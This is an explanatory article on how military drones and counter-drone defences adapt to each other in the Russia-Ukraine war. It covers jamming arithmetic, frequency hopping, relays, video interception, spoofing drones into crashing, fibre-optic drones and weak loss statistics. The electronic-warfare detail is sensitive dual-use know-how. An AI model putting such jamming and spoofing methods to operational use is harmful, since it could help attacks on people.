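# How drones and counter-drone defences adapt to each other, and the human work this takes

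## What an adaptation cycle is

A military drone is an aircraft without a pilot on board. Since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, drones have gone from a scouting aid to the main cause of casualties at the front. *Mapping the MilTech War* (Kostiuk, Patiuk and colleagues, 2026), a report from the French Institute of International Relations (Ifri), puts drones' share of casualties at under 10 per cent in 2022 and above 70 per cent in 2025. Neither army has found a lasting defence. Ukraine has built a layered system against drones but still cannot protect its troops or the areas behind the front, according to *How drones came to decide the war in Ukraine* (2026), an explainer from Meduza, a Russian news outlet in exile. A new type of drone also works well for only some weeks or months before the enemy finds a way to counter it.

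A countermeasure is any device, tactic or software change that makes an enemy system less effective. The Kyiv Independent describes a chain in which Ukraine builds a drone, Russia fields a countermeasure, Ukraine tweaks the drone, and Russia tweaks the countermeasure. An adaptation cycle is one step in this chain. It runs from when one side fields a new measure to when the other side fields a countermeasure that works, and it includes the work people do in between. This human work raises the questions of whether a force made mostly of machines stays effective only while people keep redesigning it, and whether an AI system hostile to people could do the redesigning itself.

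### The drones and what they depend on

The most common strike drone at the front is the FPV (first-person view) drone, a small, cheap machine that a pilot steers using its onboard camera, usually straight into the target. Ukraine produced 4.5 million of them in 2025, according to Oleksandra Molloy's *Drones in Modern Warfare (2024-2026)*, a study for the Australian Army's research centre. Reconnaissance drones, from shop-bought quadcopters to fixed-wing aircraft such as Russia's Orlan-10, find targets and correct artillery fire. Heavy multirotor drones drop bombs and lay mines, and at night they carry food and ammunition to trenches that trucks cannot reach. Loitering munitions, such as Russia's Lancet, circle over an area until a target appears.

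Other drones fly much further, including the Shahed-type drone, an Iranian-designed one-way attack drone whose Russian versions are called Geran. CSIS's *From Shahed to Geran* dates the first shipment to Russia to mid-August 2022 and the first documented use in Ukraine to September 2022. Ukraine uses its own long-range drones to attack Russian refineries and air bases. Both sides also use interceptor drones to destroy other drones in the air.

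A remotely flown drone needs a control link to its pilot, a way to navigate, and a way to see the target. An enemy can attack each of these, most often with electronic warfare, the use of radio energy to detect, block or deceive enemy electronics. The control link is usually a radio signal, which the enemy can jam by drowning it in noise. Drones usually navigate by satellite, and the enemy can jam those signals too, or spoof them by sending a false signal that the receiver takes for the true one. *Speed and Risk* (Schwennesen, Hardy and Remler, 2026), an article based partly on visits to Ukrainian units and workshops, reports that front-line drone operators now assume they will have no satellite navigation and rely mainly on knowing the terrain.

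Steering a drone by sight requires a camera and, if the pilot is on the ground, a radio link to send back the video, separate from the one that carries the pilot's commands. Either link can fail while the other still works. Schwennesen and his co-authors write that in spring 2024 new Ukrainian software made the control link much harder to jam, and Russian units switched to jamming the video.

Drone cameras can also fail without jamming. David Axe, a journalist writing for CEPA (the Center for European Policy Analysis, a Washington think tank), describes how Russian forces waited for the fogs of late 2025, which blinded the daylight cameras on most Ukrainian drones. Their armoured vehicles began moving again in October, and in early November they broke through Ukrainian lines around the city of Pokrovsk. Ukraine then fitted a significant share of its small drones with thermal cameras, which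 detect heat and work through fog. Russian gains peaked at about 27 square miles a day at the start of December and fell to four by the end of the month. Axe credits the thermal cameras. The timing fits, but the daily gains don't show how much of the slowdown came from the cameras and how much from the weather or Russia's losses, which he puts at 35,000 killed and wounded in December alone.

Both armies also target drone pilots. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2024) already described the hunt for drone operators, using software that tracks their drones, as a key part of the contest.

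Not every drone has all of these weak points. A Shahed-type drone flying to fixed coordinates can do without a pilot's link or a camera, but it depends heavily on navigation. A fibre-optic drone trails a thin glass cable back to its pilot, so it needs no radio link. Terminal guidance, onboard software that steers the last part of the flight, lets a drone that loses contact with its pilot near the target still hit it. Each of these designs was a response to jamming, and each has led to new countermeasures.

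### Seven steps

Adaptive work is the labour that keeps a system effective against a changing enemy. It has seven steps: people notice that something has stopped working, diagnose why, design a change, test it, build it in large numbers, distribute it, and train others to use it.

An invented example shows how the steps follow one another. Suppose a brigade normally loses three in ten of its FPV drones before they reach a target, and one week it loses seven in ten. The pilots blame the cold and then each other, until on the fifth day an officer compares the flight logs and notices that the losses cluster around one village. A technician makes the diagnosis from the recordings. The picture breaks up while the drone still responds to the controls, so the enemy must be jamming the video link. An engineer needs only an afternoon to design a change, which is to use a different video transmitter.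 When he tests it in a field behind the front, the picture holds but the transmitter overheats, and he has to try again. The workshop then waits for 2,000 transmitters and solders them in. Drivers distribute the new drones along with new receivers, because the pilots' old goggles cannot pick up the new signal. Finally, the pilots train for two days, mostly to learn that the new picture fades sooner behind trees. Five weeks have passed by the time they finish, and an enemy jamming crew then notices that it is no longer cutting off the drones' video.

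A cycle can stall at any of these steps. Schwennesen and his co-authors describe a Russian developer, Aleksandr Barashkov, who saw the need for an encrypted control link in 2023, before Ukraine had fielded its own in large numbers. He and his colleagues built one that worked. The Russian procurement authorities derided it and kept buying drones that Ukrainian jammers could bring down because they used ordinary civilian radios. The cycle stalled after notice, diagnosis and design had all succeeded.

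Ukraine has also had trouble with later steps on the list. The Cipher Brief describes soldiers messaging factories directly, so engineers hear of faults almost at once, but the country struggles to track the many parallel fixes and get the good ones to everybody. It judges that Russia now scales up its countermeasures faster than Ukraine scales up its inventions. Schwennesen and his co-authors call Russian innovation cycles "markedly slower". Both judgments can be true if Ukraine is quicker to find a fix and Russia is quicker to mass-produce one.

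### How long a cycle takes

Published estimates run from a week to half a year, partly because they measure different things.

Samuel Bendett, who follows military drones at the American think tank CNA, concluded in the summer of 2025 that both sides were developing new drones and new defences on a cycle of two weeks to three months, CEPA reports. In the Center for the National Interest's interview *The Drone War Over Ukraine (w/ Samuel Bendett)*, he says that a technological advantage lasts three weeks to three months. The ranges are close, but development time and the life of an advantage need not match. For example, an army could bring out a new drone every two weeks while its enemy took three months to stop any of them.

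David Kirichenko, a war correspondent whom Axe also quotes, says the "adaptation and countermeasure cycle" usually takes a few months and sometimes a few weeks. His example of a faster cycle is a change of radio frequency, or frequency hopping, in which a link switches rapidly among many channels in an order the enemy does not know. His estimate comes closest to the adaptation cycle as defined above because it covers both the adaptation and the countermeasure.

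Molloy reports that major changes to Ukraine's long-range drones take four to six weeks, with smaller changes made continuously. That figure covers only Ukraine's development time, not the time Russia takes to respond. She writes that FPV drones change faster, and one of her interviewees described weekly changes.

Schwennesen and colleagues put the average Ukrainian innovation cycle at six months, but in the same article they relay a claim by Oleksandr Yakovenko, founder of the drone maker TAF Industries, that Ukrainian firms iterate every week. Yakovenko was replying to the head of the German arms company Rheinmetall, who had compared Ukrainian drone development to playing with Lego, so he had good reason to make it sound fast. Still, the two figures probably differ mostly because they measure different things. A change as small as moving an antenna counts as an iteration. Kostiuk and colleagues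 count only large shifts, such as the arrival of the FPV drone or of the fibre-optic cable, and find eight of them between spring 2022 and the end of 2025, some overlapping, which is roughly one every six months.

The cycles may well be getting shorter, but the estimates do not establish it. The Modern War Institute at West Point, introducing a podcast with Bendett three and a half years into the war, asserts that each innovation brings a briefer advantage than the one before. Earlier in the war, however, Breaking Defense reported that Ukrainian and NATO specialists at an electronic warfare conference were already saying technology needed an upgrade about every eight weeks, which is within Bendett's later range.

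How long an adaptation cycle takes depends a good deal on what has to change. Software costs almost nothing to copy. The Ukrainian control software of 2024 ran on the civilian receivers and flight controllers that soldiers already had, so building and distributing it only required loading a file onto each drone. The remaining slow steps were diagnosis, design and testing.

To change a drone's radio, somebody has to buy and fit the parts, change the pilot's equipment to match, and decide what to do with stored drones that carry the old one. Many of the parts come from abroad, and Molloy describes an almost total dependence on China for motors, magnets, microelectronics and processors.

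A new engine affects even more of the design, because it changes the aircraft's weight, balance, fuel and speed. The aircraft then needs new flight tests and often a new airframe, and the factory has to find a supplier who can deliver thousands of engines. The building step alone can take most of the time. Kostiuk and colleagues report that Ukraine was experimenting with fibre-optic drones in 2022 but then had great difficulty producing them in quantity, so a design can exist long before it makes any difference at the front. The slower change may also give a longer advantage if the enemy needs new hardware to counter it.

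### Hiding and finding

*Why Drones Have Not Revolutionized War* (Calcara, Gilli and colleagues, *International Security*, 2022) traces the open-ended race between air forces and air defences to the 1960s, long before the FPV drone, when better sensors and guided missiles made it likely that a defender who could detect an aircraft could also shoot it down. The article builds on political scientist Stephen Biddle's argument that armies on land survived modern firepower through cover, concealment, dispersion and close cooperation between small units. The air offers much less to hide behind, so air forces and air defences compete to hide from the enemy's sensors while finding the enemy's targets.

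Radar is one example of why that is hard. It has to transmit to search the sky, and any aircraft with the right receiver can use the transmission to locate it. Engineers can make the radar hop between frequencies to escape jamming, but this works only while the radar is more advanced than the jammer. This commits both sides to what the article calls a "never-ending technological race".

From this theory, Calcara and his co-authors predict that losses will depend on the relative skill and equipment of the two sides. They expect the stronger side to use drones more, because drones need costly support and trained people, and close combat to continue, because troops on the ground can still hide. If drones had overturned air war, as believers in a drone revolution hold, they should suffer few losses over defended territory, or be able to strike there anyway, or destroy air defences systematically.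 Weaker armies should also rely on them most, and ground combat should fade. The researchers tested both sets of predictions on the wars in Libya (2019–2020), Syria (2011–2021) and Nagorno-Karabakh (2020), and concluded that the evidence favoured their own.

A given radar or jamming method goes out of date, but a side with better crews and engineers can stay ahead for years by replacing it in time. The theory does not predict how long any one device will remain effective.

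Its evidence also comes only from large drones, which weigh more than 600 kilograms and fly at medium altitude for many hours. The argument seems to hold for that class in Ukraine. Lawfare applies the same argument to Russian air defences and quotes a Ukrainian pilot who gave the American Gray Eagle drone a 90 per cent chance of being shot down.

Small drones fit the theory less neatly. Molloy did find that "No technical advantage proved enduring without continuous modification", as the theory would predict. But an army that can lose most of its drones and still get enough through has less need to hide them. And Ukraine, the weaker side by most measures, has relied on drones at least as heavily as Russia. *The drone revolution?*, a later article, criticises the debate for sorting analysts into believers and sceptics, with little room in between. Kostiuk and colleagues take a middle position,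 treating the rise of the small drone as partly a result of the weakness of both air forces, and not as a replacement for air power.

### How good the evidence is

Most of the numbers about this war come from people with a stake in it. Yakovenko, who sells drones, attributes 90 per cent of confirmed Russian combat losses in 2025 to them. Molloy attributes 60 to 70 per cent of Russian equipment losses and about 80 per cent of casualties to them. These percentages are shares of different things, and outsiders can seldom check how wartime losses are counted. Russia's defence ministry claims to have shot down 9,418 Ukrainian drones in May 2026, a figure supported only by the ministry's own word.

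Secrecy obscures adaptation cycles more than exaggeration does. Bendett cautions in his interview with the Center for the National Interest that outsiders see only the official information. A unit with a working countermeasure has good reason to keep quiet about it, which makes the start of a cycle hard to date. CNAS points out that many drone technologies are commercial, so each side soon copies the other's innovations, and it can be hard to tell who moved first.

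Much of the evidence on how Ukraine adapts comes from two studies. Molloy's covers June 2024 to June 2026 and draws on 38 interviews, none longer than an hour, with soldiers, engineers, officials and analysts. She coded the transcripts for recurring themes. Twenty interviews were translated from Ukrainian. All the participants were Ukrainian or Australian citizens, and all are anonymous. Anonymity lets serving soldiers speak, but it prevents anyone else from checking what they said. Molloy warns against reading the findings as "universal or definitive".

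Interviews of this kind are good evidence of how the work feels and where it gets stuck, but weaker evidence for numbers. The study's figures need care. It attributes about 80 per cent of casualties to drones in one passage and the majority to artillery in another, and it calls the growth from 5,000 drones a year to 4.5 million a 900 per cent increase, when production had grown 900-fold. It gives no footnote or numbered participant as the source for its figure of four to six weeks for long-range drones.

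The Ifri report covers 2022 to 2025 and draws on open sources, conferences, research trips to Ukraine, and interviews there and in NATO countries. NATO's Allied Command Transformation supported the work, and a Ukrainian colonel commented on the draft. Neither fact discredits the report, but it describes the war from Ukraine's side and is meant to draw lessons for NATO. Kostiuk and colleagues say that some companies they approached declined to be interviewed or to share technical data, because of Ukrainian rules on data and the danger to soldiers who use the equipment. They also say that tactical lessons about drones, AI and electronic warfare can go out of date within weeks.

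## Radio jamming and frequency changes at the Ukrainian front

The contest over drone radio links began with the Mavic, a small camera quadcopter made by the Chinese company DJI and sold in shops. In spring 2022 Ukrainian soldiers used it to find Russian armoured columns beyond the horizon, at a range of 8 to 10 kilometres according to Kostiuk and colleagues. Russia brought in truck-mounted jammers, and Ukraine strengthened its signals. First-person-view (FPV) drones then arrived, and by the end of 2023 some jammers were small enough for one soldier to carry. After that, the main change was in the frequencies used.

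### From truck to backpack, 2022–2023

A large jammer can drown out ordinary control links over a wide area, but it weighs several tonnes, needs a crew, and gives away its position whenever it transmits. *Meatgrinder*, a 2023 report by Jack Watling and Nick Reynolds of the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI) in London, estimated that Russia had at least one major electronic warfare system for every 10 kilometres of front. The crews mostly targeted drones and made little effort to coordinate with other Russian units, so those units probably lost some of their own signals.

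Ukraine responded to the trucks by fitting the Mavics with signal amplifiers, remote antennas and second batteries. A remote antenna lets the pilot stay under cover while the transmitter stands somewhere higher or further forward. Kostiuk and colleagues say the modified drones had a range of 10.5 kilometres by autumn 2022, only slightly more than the range they give for an unmodified Mavic. A soldier whom Molloy interviewed described a much larger gain, from 3 kilometres for a standard Mavic to 15 kilometres out and 15 back, if the crew was lucky and met no jamming. The two accounts differ by a factor of about three on the range of an unmodified Mavic, perhaps because one gives the range in good conditions and the other the range at the front. Either way, a stronger signal meant that each Russian truck could protect a smaller area.

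FPV drones, which arrived in early 2023, made defence harder because a jammer every 10 kilometres could not protect every vehicle and dugout. During 2023 engineers therefore built jammers weighing 1 to 30 kilograms, and signals intelligence units listened for the drones' frequencies so that crews could jam those frequencies.

With small jammers, the troops themselves have to carry the devices, charge them and keep their settings up to date. *The silent electronic battleground shaping the future of warfare*, a 2026 Wall Street Journal report republished by the Indian newspaper Mint, describes a workshop of Ukraine's Azov Brigade that builds jammers inside black plastic cases like those for tools. Each jammer has four antennas, reaches several hundred yards and transmits on the frequencies that the unit believes Russia is using at the time. If the unit is wrong, the soldiers beside the jammer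 are unprotected. The number of jammers has grown with the number of things to protect. One Ukrainian firm, December1, sold dozens a month in 2024 and now sells thousands.

### How a small jammer overpowers a distant transmitter

A drone's receiver can follow its pilot only while the pilot's signal stands out from the noise. Engineers describe the contest with the jamming-to-signal ratio, J/S, which compares the strength of the two when they arrive at the receiver. In its simplest textbook form it is:

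J/S = (jammer power ÷ transmitter power) × (transmitter distance ÷ jammer distance)²

Both distances are measured to the receiver, which for a control link is on the drone. The formula assumes that the signals travel through free space, with nothing in the way, and that the pilot and the jammer have equally good antennas. Distance is squared because radio energy spreads out as it travels, so a signal is a quarter as strong at twice the distance.

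If a pilot's 1-watt transmitter is 10 kilometres from the drone and a 10-watt jammer is 0.5 kilometres from it, the jammer has 10 times the power and is 20 times closer. Signal strength falls with the square of distance, so the noise reaching the drone is 10 × 20², or 4,000, times as strong as the pilot's signal. Engineers usually express such ratios in decibels (dB), where every tenfold increase adds 10, so 4,000 is about 36 dB. The jammer's extra power supplies 10 dB and its position supplies the other 26, which is why a jammer that a soldier can carry can drown out the signal from a transmitter far behind the enemy's lines.

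Frequency hopping reduces this advantage. If the link jumps among 100 channels in an order the jamming crew does not know, the crew can spread the jammer's 10 watts over all 100, leaving a tenth of a watt in each. The jammer's advantage then falls by 20 dB to 16 dB, so the noise is still 40 times as strong as the signal.

A relay, usually a second drone that picks up the pilot's signal and sends it on, shortens the distance the signal must travel to reach the strike drone. With a 1-watt relay 1 kilometre from the strike drone, the last leg is a tenth as long and the signal arrives 100 times as strong. This lowers the jamming-to-signal ratio by another 20 dB, to about −4 dB. The signal is then about two and a half times as strong as the jamming noise, and the link can survive.

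The same formula gives the distance at which jammer and signal are equally strong, a rough measure of how much ground the jammer protects.

| Link | Noise relative to signal, jammer 0.5 km away | In decibels | Jammer's distance at which noise equals signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed channel | 4,000 times | 36 | 32 km |
| Hopping over 100 channels | 40 times | 16 | 3.2 km |
| Hopping, with a relay 1 km from the drone | 0.4 times | −4 | 0.32 km |

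A toolbox-sized jammer is unlikely to protect 32 kilometres of front, because hills, trees, buildings and the curve of the Earth block radio, and signals near the ground usually fade faster than the formula allows. A ridge between the jammer and the drone protects the drone's link to its pilot, but a ridge between the pilot and a low-flying drone can cut that link without any jamming.

Antennas usually differ too. A directional antenna concentrates energy on one part of the sky, and a receiver can use several antennas to reject signals from the direction of a jammer. Russia has used such multi-antenna receivers for satellite navigation. According to Mint, the Ukrainian jamming unit Night Watch discovered them on Russian drones and missiles at the end of 2024. Night Watch and a manufacturer worked around the clock for three months to counter them. Russia then went from four antennas to eight,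 then 16, then 32.

Receivers also differ in how much noise they tolerate. A slow link with plenty of error correction, carrying little more than stick movements, can work even when the noise is somewhat stronger than the signal. A detailed video link normally needs a signal well above the noise, so at −4 dB the pilot might keep control but lose the picture.

The jammer also reaches the relay in the example. If the relay hovers on the straight line between the pilot and the strike drone, it is 9 kilometres from the pilot and at most 1.5 kilometres from the jammer. On the same assumptions, the noise there is at least 3.6 times as strong as the pilot's signal, even with hopping. The crew would have to move the link between pilot and relay to a frequency the jammer doesn't cover, or use a better antenna or a stronger transmitter.

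As a drone approaches a jammer beside its target, its distance from the jammer shrinks and the ratio climbs steeply, so a link that has held for 10 kilometres can still fail in the last few hundred metres. Terminal guidance is meant to keep the drone on target if that happens.

### Wider bands and hopping links, 2023–2025

In 2023 most FPV control links worked in two bands, around 868 and 915 megahertz (MHz). Regulators in Europe and America leave these bands open to unlicensed devices, so cheap radios for them were already on sale. Molloy reports that between 2024 and 2025 the links spread down to 300–400 MHz and up to 1,200 MHz.

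This made jamming harder, as the arithmetic of the worked example shows. Suppose a crew had been filling 30 MHz of spectrum around the two old bands and now has to fill the 900 MHz between 300 and 1,200. The same power then leaves a thirtieth as much for each MHz, a loss of about 15 dB. To make up the loss, the crew needs either 30 times the power or 30 jammers, each covering a slice of the spectrum. Hardware limits are another reason to use more jammers, since an antenna or amplifier that works well at 400 MHz usually works badly at 1,200. Molloy finds that the wider range required far more jammers than before and that those along the front still don't cover all of it, leaving gaps that pilots can look for.

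Changing frequencies also burdens the drone side, though less than the jamming side. A simple antenna for 300 MHz is about 25 centimetres long, compared with about 8 for 915 MHz, and the longer antenna is awkward on a small quadcopter. Somebody also has to refit the older drones and tell friendly jamming crews which frequencies not to jam.

Finding an unjammed frequency also takes human work. Báo Lâm Đồng's *Quân đội Nga liên tục đổi tần số và lập mạng lưới*, an article in a Vietnamese newspaper, relays an account from the commander of a Russian unit that drives ground robots near Sloviansk and Kramatorsk. His technicians monitor the radio spectrum, work out which frequencies Ukraine is jamming, and reprogram the robots to use others. This takes about a week on average. The account is second-hand. It describes ground robots, but the job is much the same for drones. A week is near the short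 end of the published estimates for an adaptation cycle, as expected when only settings change.

Frequency hopping automates part of that job, so nobody has to search by hand for a free frequency each time the enemy finds the old one. The jamming crew can spread its power thinly across every channel, as in the worked example. If it concentrates on 10 channels out of 100, the noise there is ten times stronger, but nine-tenths of the transmissions get through, and error correction may repair the rest. A faster jammer can try to detect each hop and transmit on the same channel before the link moves on, but it needs a quick receiver and a position from which its signal arrives in time.

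By 2025 jamming with plain noise was working less well. In Novyny.LIVE's *Hunting drones*, Yaroslav Filimonov, who runs the Ukrainian jammer maker Kvertus, writes that drones were getting more resistant firmware and new frequencies, and that the effective range of noise jammers was shrinking dramatically. He recommends combining jammers with receivers that detect and analyse a drone's signal from tens of kilometres away. Kvertus sells such systems, so he has a commercial interest in this diagnosis. It is still consistent with the arithmetic of jamming, because a crew that knows which few channels matter can recover most of the power it would waste on the others.

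A crew that knows a drone's signal in detail can also do more than block it. Laichter and Moroziuk (2026), in *Electronic warfare in Ukraine, explained*, interviewed an officer with the call sign "Secret", whose unit in Ukraine's 112th Territorial Defence Brigade jams Russian drones. Some of these drones turn back towards the last place where they had a stable signal. The unit jams one until it turns, stops jamming until it flies forward again, and repeats this until the drone runs out of fuel. For a time the unit could imitate the pilot and command a drone to reconnect. The drone dropped its real link, failed to find another and fell.

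These methods use little power but much skilled labour, because someone has to record an unfamiliar signal, work out its structure and predict what the drone will do. Laichter and Moroziuk report that Secret expects his soldiers to identify new signals and test countermeasures on their own, then share what works with other units. These countermeasures depend on details that a programmer can change. Filimonov says Russia has been adding protection against false commands along with its new frequencies, which makes the older methods steadily less useful.

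Molloy describes drones with Ukrainian SIM cards that connect to their pilots through commercial mobile networks, including Kyivstar and Vodafone, instead of military or hobby radios. Ukraine could not jam these links without disrupting phone service for its own soldiers and civilians in the area, but a network operator can disconnect any SIM card it identifies as a drone's.

### Analogue video that the enemy could watch

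A drone receives control signals from the pilot and transmits video back to a receiver in the pilot's goggles or ground station. Jamming noise therefore has to reach that receiver to spoil the picture. Picking up the video signal is much easier than jamming it, since anyone within range of the drone can receive it.

Early FPV drones sent analogue video, the technology of old television broadcasts. It was cheap and had almost no delay, but it had no protection against interception. Most of these links used one main frequency, according to an interviewee in Molloy's study, so a soldier with a portable receiver and an antenna could easily tune in and see what the pilot saw. The video showed where the drone was flying and what it was about to attack. Soldiers at the target could then take cover or start a jammer.

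*Electronic Warfare Cyberattacks, Countermeasures and Modern Defensive Strategies of UAV Avionics* (Yu, Kolotylo and colleagues, 2025) classes eavesdropping as a passive attack and jamming as an active one. Jamming breaks up the pilot's picture, but eavesdropping on the video changes nothing the pilot can see, so it is much harder to notice that anything needs fixing.

A crew that is watching a drone's intercepted analogue video loses that view if it jams the video signal. This may be one reason to attack the control link first, as Russian units did until 2024.

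The move to digital video with frequency hopping closed most of this gap. A listener now has to follow the hops and decode the data, which may be impossible before the drone arrives if the link is encrypted. Digital equipment is generally more expensive, and its picture tends to freeze or vanish suddenly as the signal weakens, whereas an analogue picture fills with snow and gives the pilot some warning. Molloy's interviewee said that circuit boards, software and frequencies had all changed within a year of FPV use.

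The change is incomplete. Mint reports that the Ukrainian manufacturer Phantom Defense intercepts video from Russian drones to confirm that its jammers have worked, so many Russian drones must still be sending video that the firm can read.

### Relays and what they cost

A relay drone also helps by flying high. A drone that drops behind a ridge or flies down a street may lose contact with a pilot 10 kilometres away but still have a clear line to another drone overhead. Relays also work over longer distances. The same Vietnamese article cites Serhii Beskrestnov, a Ukrainian radio specialist known as "Flash", as saying that Russian relay drones fly at up to 2,200 metres to pass signals over the horizon between ground antennas in Russia and attack drones deep inside Ukraine.

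Each relay added to the chain reduces how much data it can carry and adds delay, and Beskrestnov says that Russia uses only two or three relays at once. Delay is a serious problem for a pilot steering by video, because a drone flying at 100 kilometres an hour covers about 14 metres in half a second. A relay also requires an aircraft, a battery and often a second crew, and its transmissions help the enemy find it. If it goes down, every drone that depends on it may lose contact at once.

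The Institute for the Study of War's *Russia's Quest to Intensify the Theater-Wide Battlefield Air Interdiction Campaign* (2026) reports that since late 2025 Russian forces have used mesh networks, in which each drone passes on signals for others, to support long-range links. They have also upgraded their mothership drones, which carry smaller drones. Molloy describes a fixed-wing Molniya that carries a small FPV drone to a release point, from which the FPV drone continues alone. This saves the FPV drone's battery for the attack, but the pilot's signal still has to cover the whole distance, by relay or some other route.

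### How many drones jamming stops

Probably the best-known figure for Ukraine's drone losses is RUSI's 2023 estimate of about 10,000 a month. It is now out of date. By 2025 Ukraine was using up more than 200,000 drones a month on average, according to Molloy. RUSI's figure covers drones of all kinds, and the report gives it alongside its account of Russian jamming without dividing the losses by cause. A count of losses also means something different when most of the drones are FPVs, because an FPV that destroys its target is counted as lost, as is one that crashes in a field.

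EurAsian Times' *90% Ukrainian FVP Drones ‘Fall Prey’ To Russian EW Attacks* cites an Izvestia report in which a Russian counter-drone unit near Bakhmut claimed that 90 per cent of Ukraine's FPV drones did not reach their targets. The headline attributes all these failures to jamming, but the article also lists distance and terrain that blocks the radio link. The unit also has a reason to give a high figure, because its job is to stop drones. Still, Jakub Jajcay, an international volunteer who served for six months on a Ukrainian FPV team in 2024 and 2025, also criticised the drones in his essay *I Fought in Ukraine and Here’s Why FPV Drones Kind of Suck* (2025).

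Most of the newer figures are for Russian drones, and they come from the Ukrainians who jam them. An officer in Ukraine's Unmanned Systems Forces told the Wall Street Journal, in a report carried by Mint, that jamming suppresses 70 to 95 per cent of the radio-controlled drones detected in his team's sector. Phantom Defense claims its systems detected more than 11,500 Russian drones over a year and neutralised about 7,500 (65 per cent). The firm sells the jammers, but its claim is better supported than the officer's because it checked the results against intercepted video. That method probably over-represents drones with poorly protected links, which are also the easiest to jam.

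Other official claims are harder to use. Maksym Skoretskyi, head of electronic warfare for Ukraine's Ground Forces, says in Censor.NET's *More than 50% of enemy aerial targets are jammed by EW systems* that jamming neutralises over half of all Russian aerial targets. His figure covers more than FPV drones and may include missiles that only missed their targets. Euromaidan Press' *Ukrainian unit downs 696 Russian drones in 19 days without firing shot* reports one regiment's tally of 646 FPV drones and 50 Molniyas, but not how many other drones got through. The largest figure, in UK Defence Journal's *Ukraine says 260000 Russian drones neutralised this year* (2026), includes drones stopped by any method, not just jamming.

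None of these figures covers Ukraine's own drones. Ukrainian specialists interviewed for LB.ua's *Вічні перегони. Як розвивається український РЕБ під час війни* (2026) say that Russian jamming is less effective than it was, especially against Starlink satellite terminals. If they are right, the Bakhmut figure is a poor guide to current conditions, but this is the judgment of one side in the war, and they give no newer figure.

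An accurate count of jammed drones can still mislead readers who mistake one percentage for another. In an invented example, an army launches 100 FPV drones in a day. Ten fail early because of wind, a bad battery or a loose connector. Enemy crews detect 60 of the other 90 and jam 45 of them. Of the 45 drones still flying, 15 fail because the pilot misjudges the approach, a hill cuts the link or the warhead does not explode, and 30 succeed. The jamming crews can truthfully report a success rate of 75 per cent of the drones they detected, although jamming stopped 45 per cent of the drones launched and 70 per cent failed from all causes.

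Sorting real losses into these groups is difficult. Jamming, a hill and a failed video transmitter can all make the pilot's picture break up and disappear. Mint notes that interference and in-flight failure can be hard to tell apart from the defender's side as well, and that Ukraine won't say how often jamming is responsible. Flight logs and recordings of the radio spectrum at the moment of loss help, but matching them takes time. Secret's unit has maps of Russian flight paths from before and after it set up one of its systems, and they show drones starting to avoid the area. That is good evidence that the jammer had an effect, because battery failures wouldn't make pilots avoid a particular area. The maps don't give a loss rate, however, and the detours shorten the drones' useful range, which a count of losses doesn't include.

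Comparing fibre-optic and radio drones flown by the same crews in the same week would give a rough estimate of how much jamming reduces the success rate. Both types face the same weather and much the same pilot errors, but fibre-optic drones have no radio link to jam. The estimate would need correcting for the cable, which adds weight and can snag. Without such a study, the choices armies make are some evidence. Vivdych (2026) reports in *20% to 70%* that fibre-optic models now account for 70 per cent of the drones Ukraine's National Guard uses, up from about a fifth. The Guard would hardly accept the extra cost and clumsiness on that scale if jamming were a minor cause of failure. Filimonov, whose company depends on drones having radio links to jam, maintains that cable did not replace radio in 2025 and that wireless drones keep the advantage wherever range and agility matter most.

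## Fibre-optic drones, nets and guns

A fibre-optic drone receives the pilot's commands and sends back its camera's picture as pulses of light along a glass thread. It has no radio receiver to jam. The drone carries the spool and lays the thread behind it as it flies, so it doesn't have to drag kilometres of cable over the ground.

### What the cable removes and what it costs

The cable protects the drone from radio detection as well as jamming, because the drone transmits no radio signals for specialists to pick up. Its pilot is also harder to find. *Hezbollah deploys a potent new weapon designed to evade Israeli detection* (Mallo, Shalev and Liebermann, 2026) reports that Russia also ran the cable to a base unit on the ground and used a second connection to link that unit to a pilot in a safer place.

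The picture also stays sharp all the way to the target, even indoors. One of Molloy's interviewees describes flying fibre-optic drones down hallways and stairwells into basements where soldiers used to be able to rest. His unit often sends one ahead of ordinary radio drones to destroy the enemy's jammer. Another interviewee describes ambushes in which the operator lands the drone near a road, watches through its camera, and takes off again when a vehicle appears.

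But Kostiuk and colleagues describe fibre-optic drones as heavier, slower and harder to control than radio ones, and the weight of the spool reduces how much explosive they can carry. In the overgrown parts of Russia's Kursk region, Russian pilots had to fly slowly to keep the cable off the trees, which gave Ukrainian soldiers time to see the drones and shoot them. Around Pokrovsk, so much used cable covered the ground that it wrapped around vehicles' wheels and tracks and could stop them after 100 metres. The fibre can also freeze, and the Ukrainian channel 24 Kanal (2026) mentions a training range near Kyiv where pilots had to stop practising because of this.

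Every flight also uses up the whole spool of cable, even if the pilot doesn't need all of it. In a blog for the magazine Kompyuternoe Obozrenie, a Ukrainian buyer of drone spools described seeing a pilot with a 20-kilometre spool hit a target at 14 kilometres. The other six kilometres of fibre, worth about $200 at current prices, were wasted.

### A week, or three years

Molloy dates the first documented use of a fibre-optic drone to 7 March 2024, when the radio specialist Serhii Beskrestnov identified a Russian FPV drone flying on a cable. She writes that Ukraine copied it a week later. But one of her interviewees says his company built its first fibre-optic drone in 2022, and Kostiuk and colleagues also date Ukraine's experiments to that year. These earlier dates seem inconsistent with the claim that Ukraine copied the Russian drone.

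The accounts are compatible because designing a fibre-optic drone is different from mass-producing one. The interviewee's company paid $1,000 for a spool with 500 metres of cable. At that price, 10 kilometres would have cost $20,000, for a drone that otherwise costs a few hundred. The design worked, but it was too expensive to sell in quantity. By about 2024, according to the Kompyuternoe Obozrenie blogger, a finished 10-kilometre spool cost $70 to $150. When the Russian drone turned up that March, Ukrainian engineers could show their own version within days because they had already done much of the thinking. After a week they probably had a handful of working drones, but they still lacked factories, spools and trained pilots.

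Russia was quicker to get fibre-optic drones. Atlantic Council's *Fiber-optic drones have emerged as critical kit for both Russia and Ukraine* traces their first use at scale to August 2024, after Ukrainian troops crossed into the Kursk region. The troops depended on a single supply road from Sumy to Sudzha, and Russian fibre-optic drones watched and attacked it for seven months, until the Ukrainians withdrew in March 2025. Ukraine lost 25 per cent more vehicles there than Russia did. It's hard to say how much the cable contributed, because that comparison covers losses to every weapon and the evidence for the drones' share comes from strike videos that Russian bloggers chose to publish. A Ukrainian medic who was there blamed fibre-optic drones for the collapse of supply, though.

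Kostiuk and colleagues date Russia's production surge to November 2024. Ukraine caught up around the middle of 2025, and within months its government had approved more than 80 domestic fibre-optic models. The drones took more than a year to reach the front in large numbers, compared with the week in Molloy's account.

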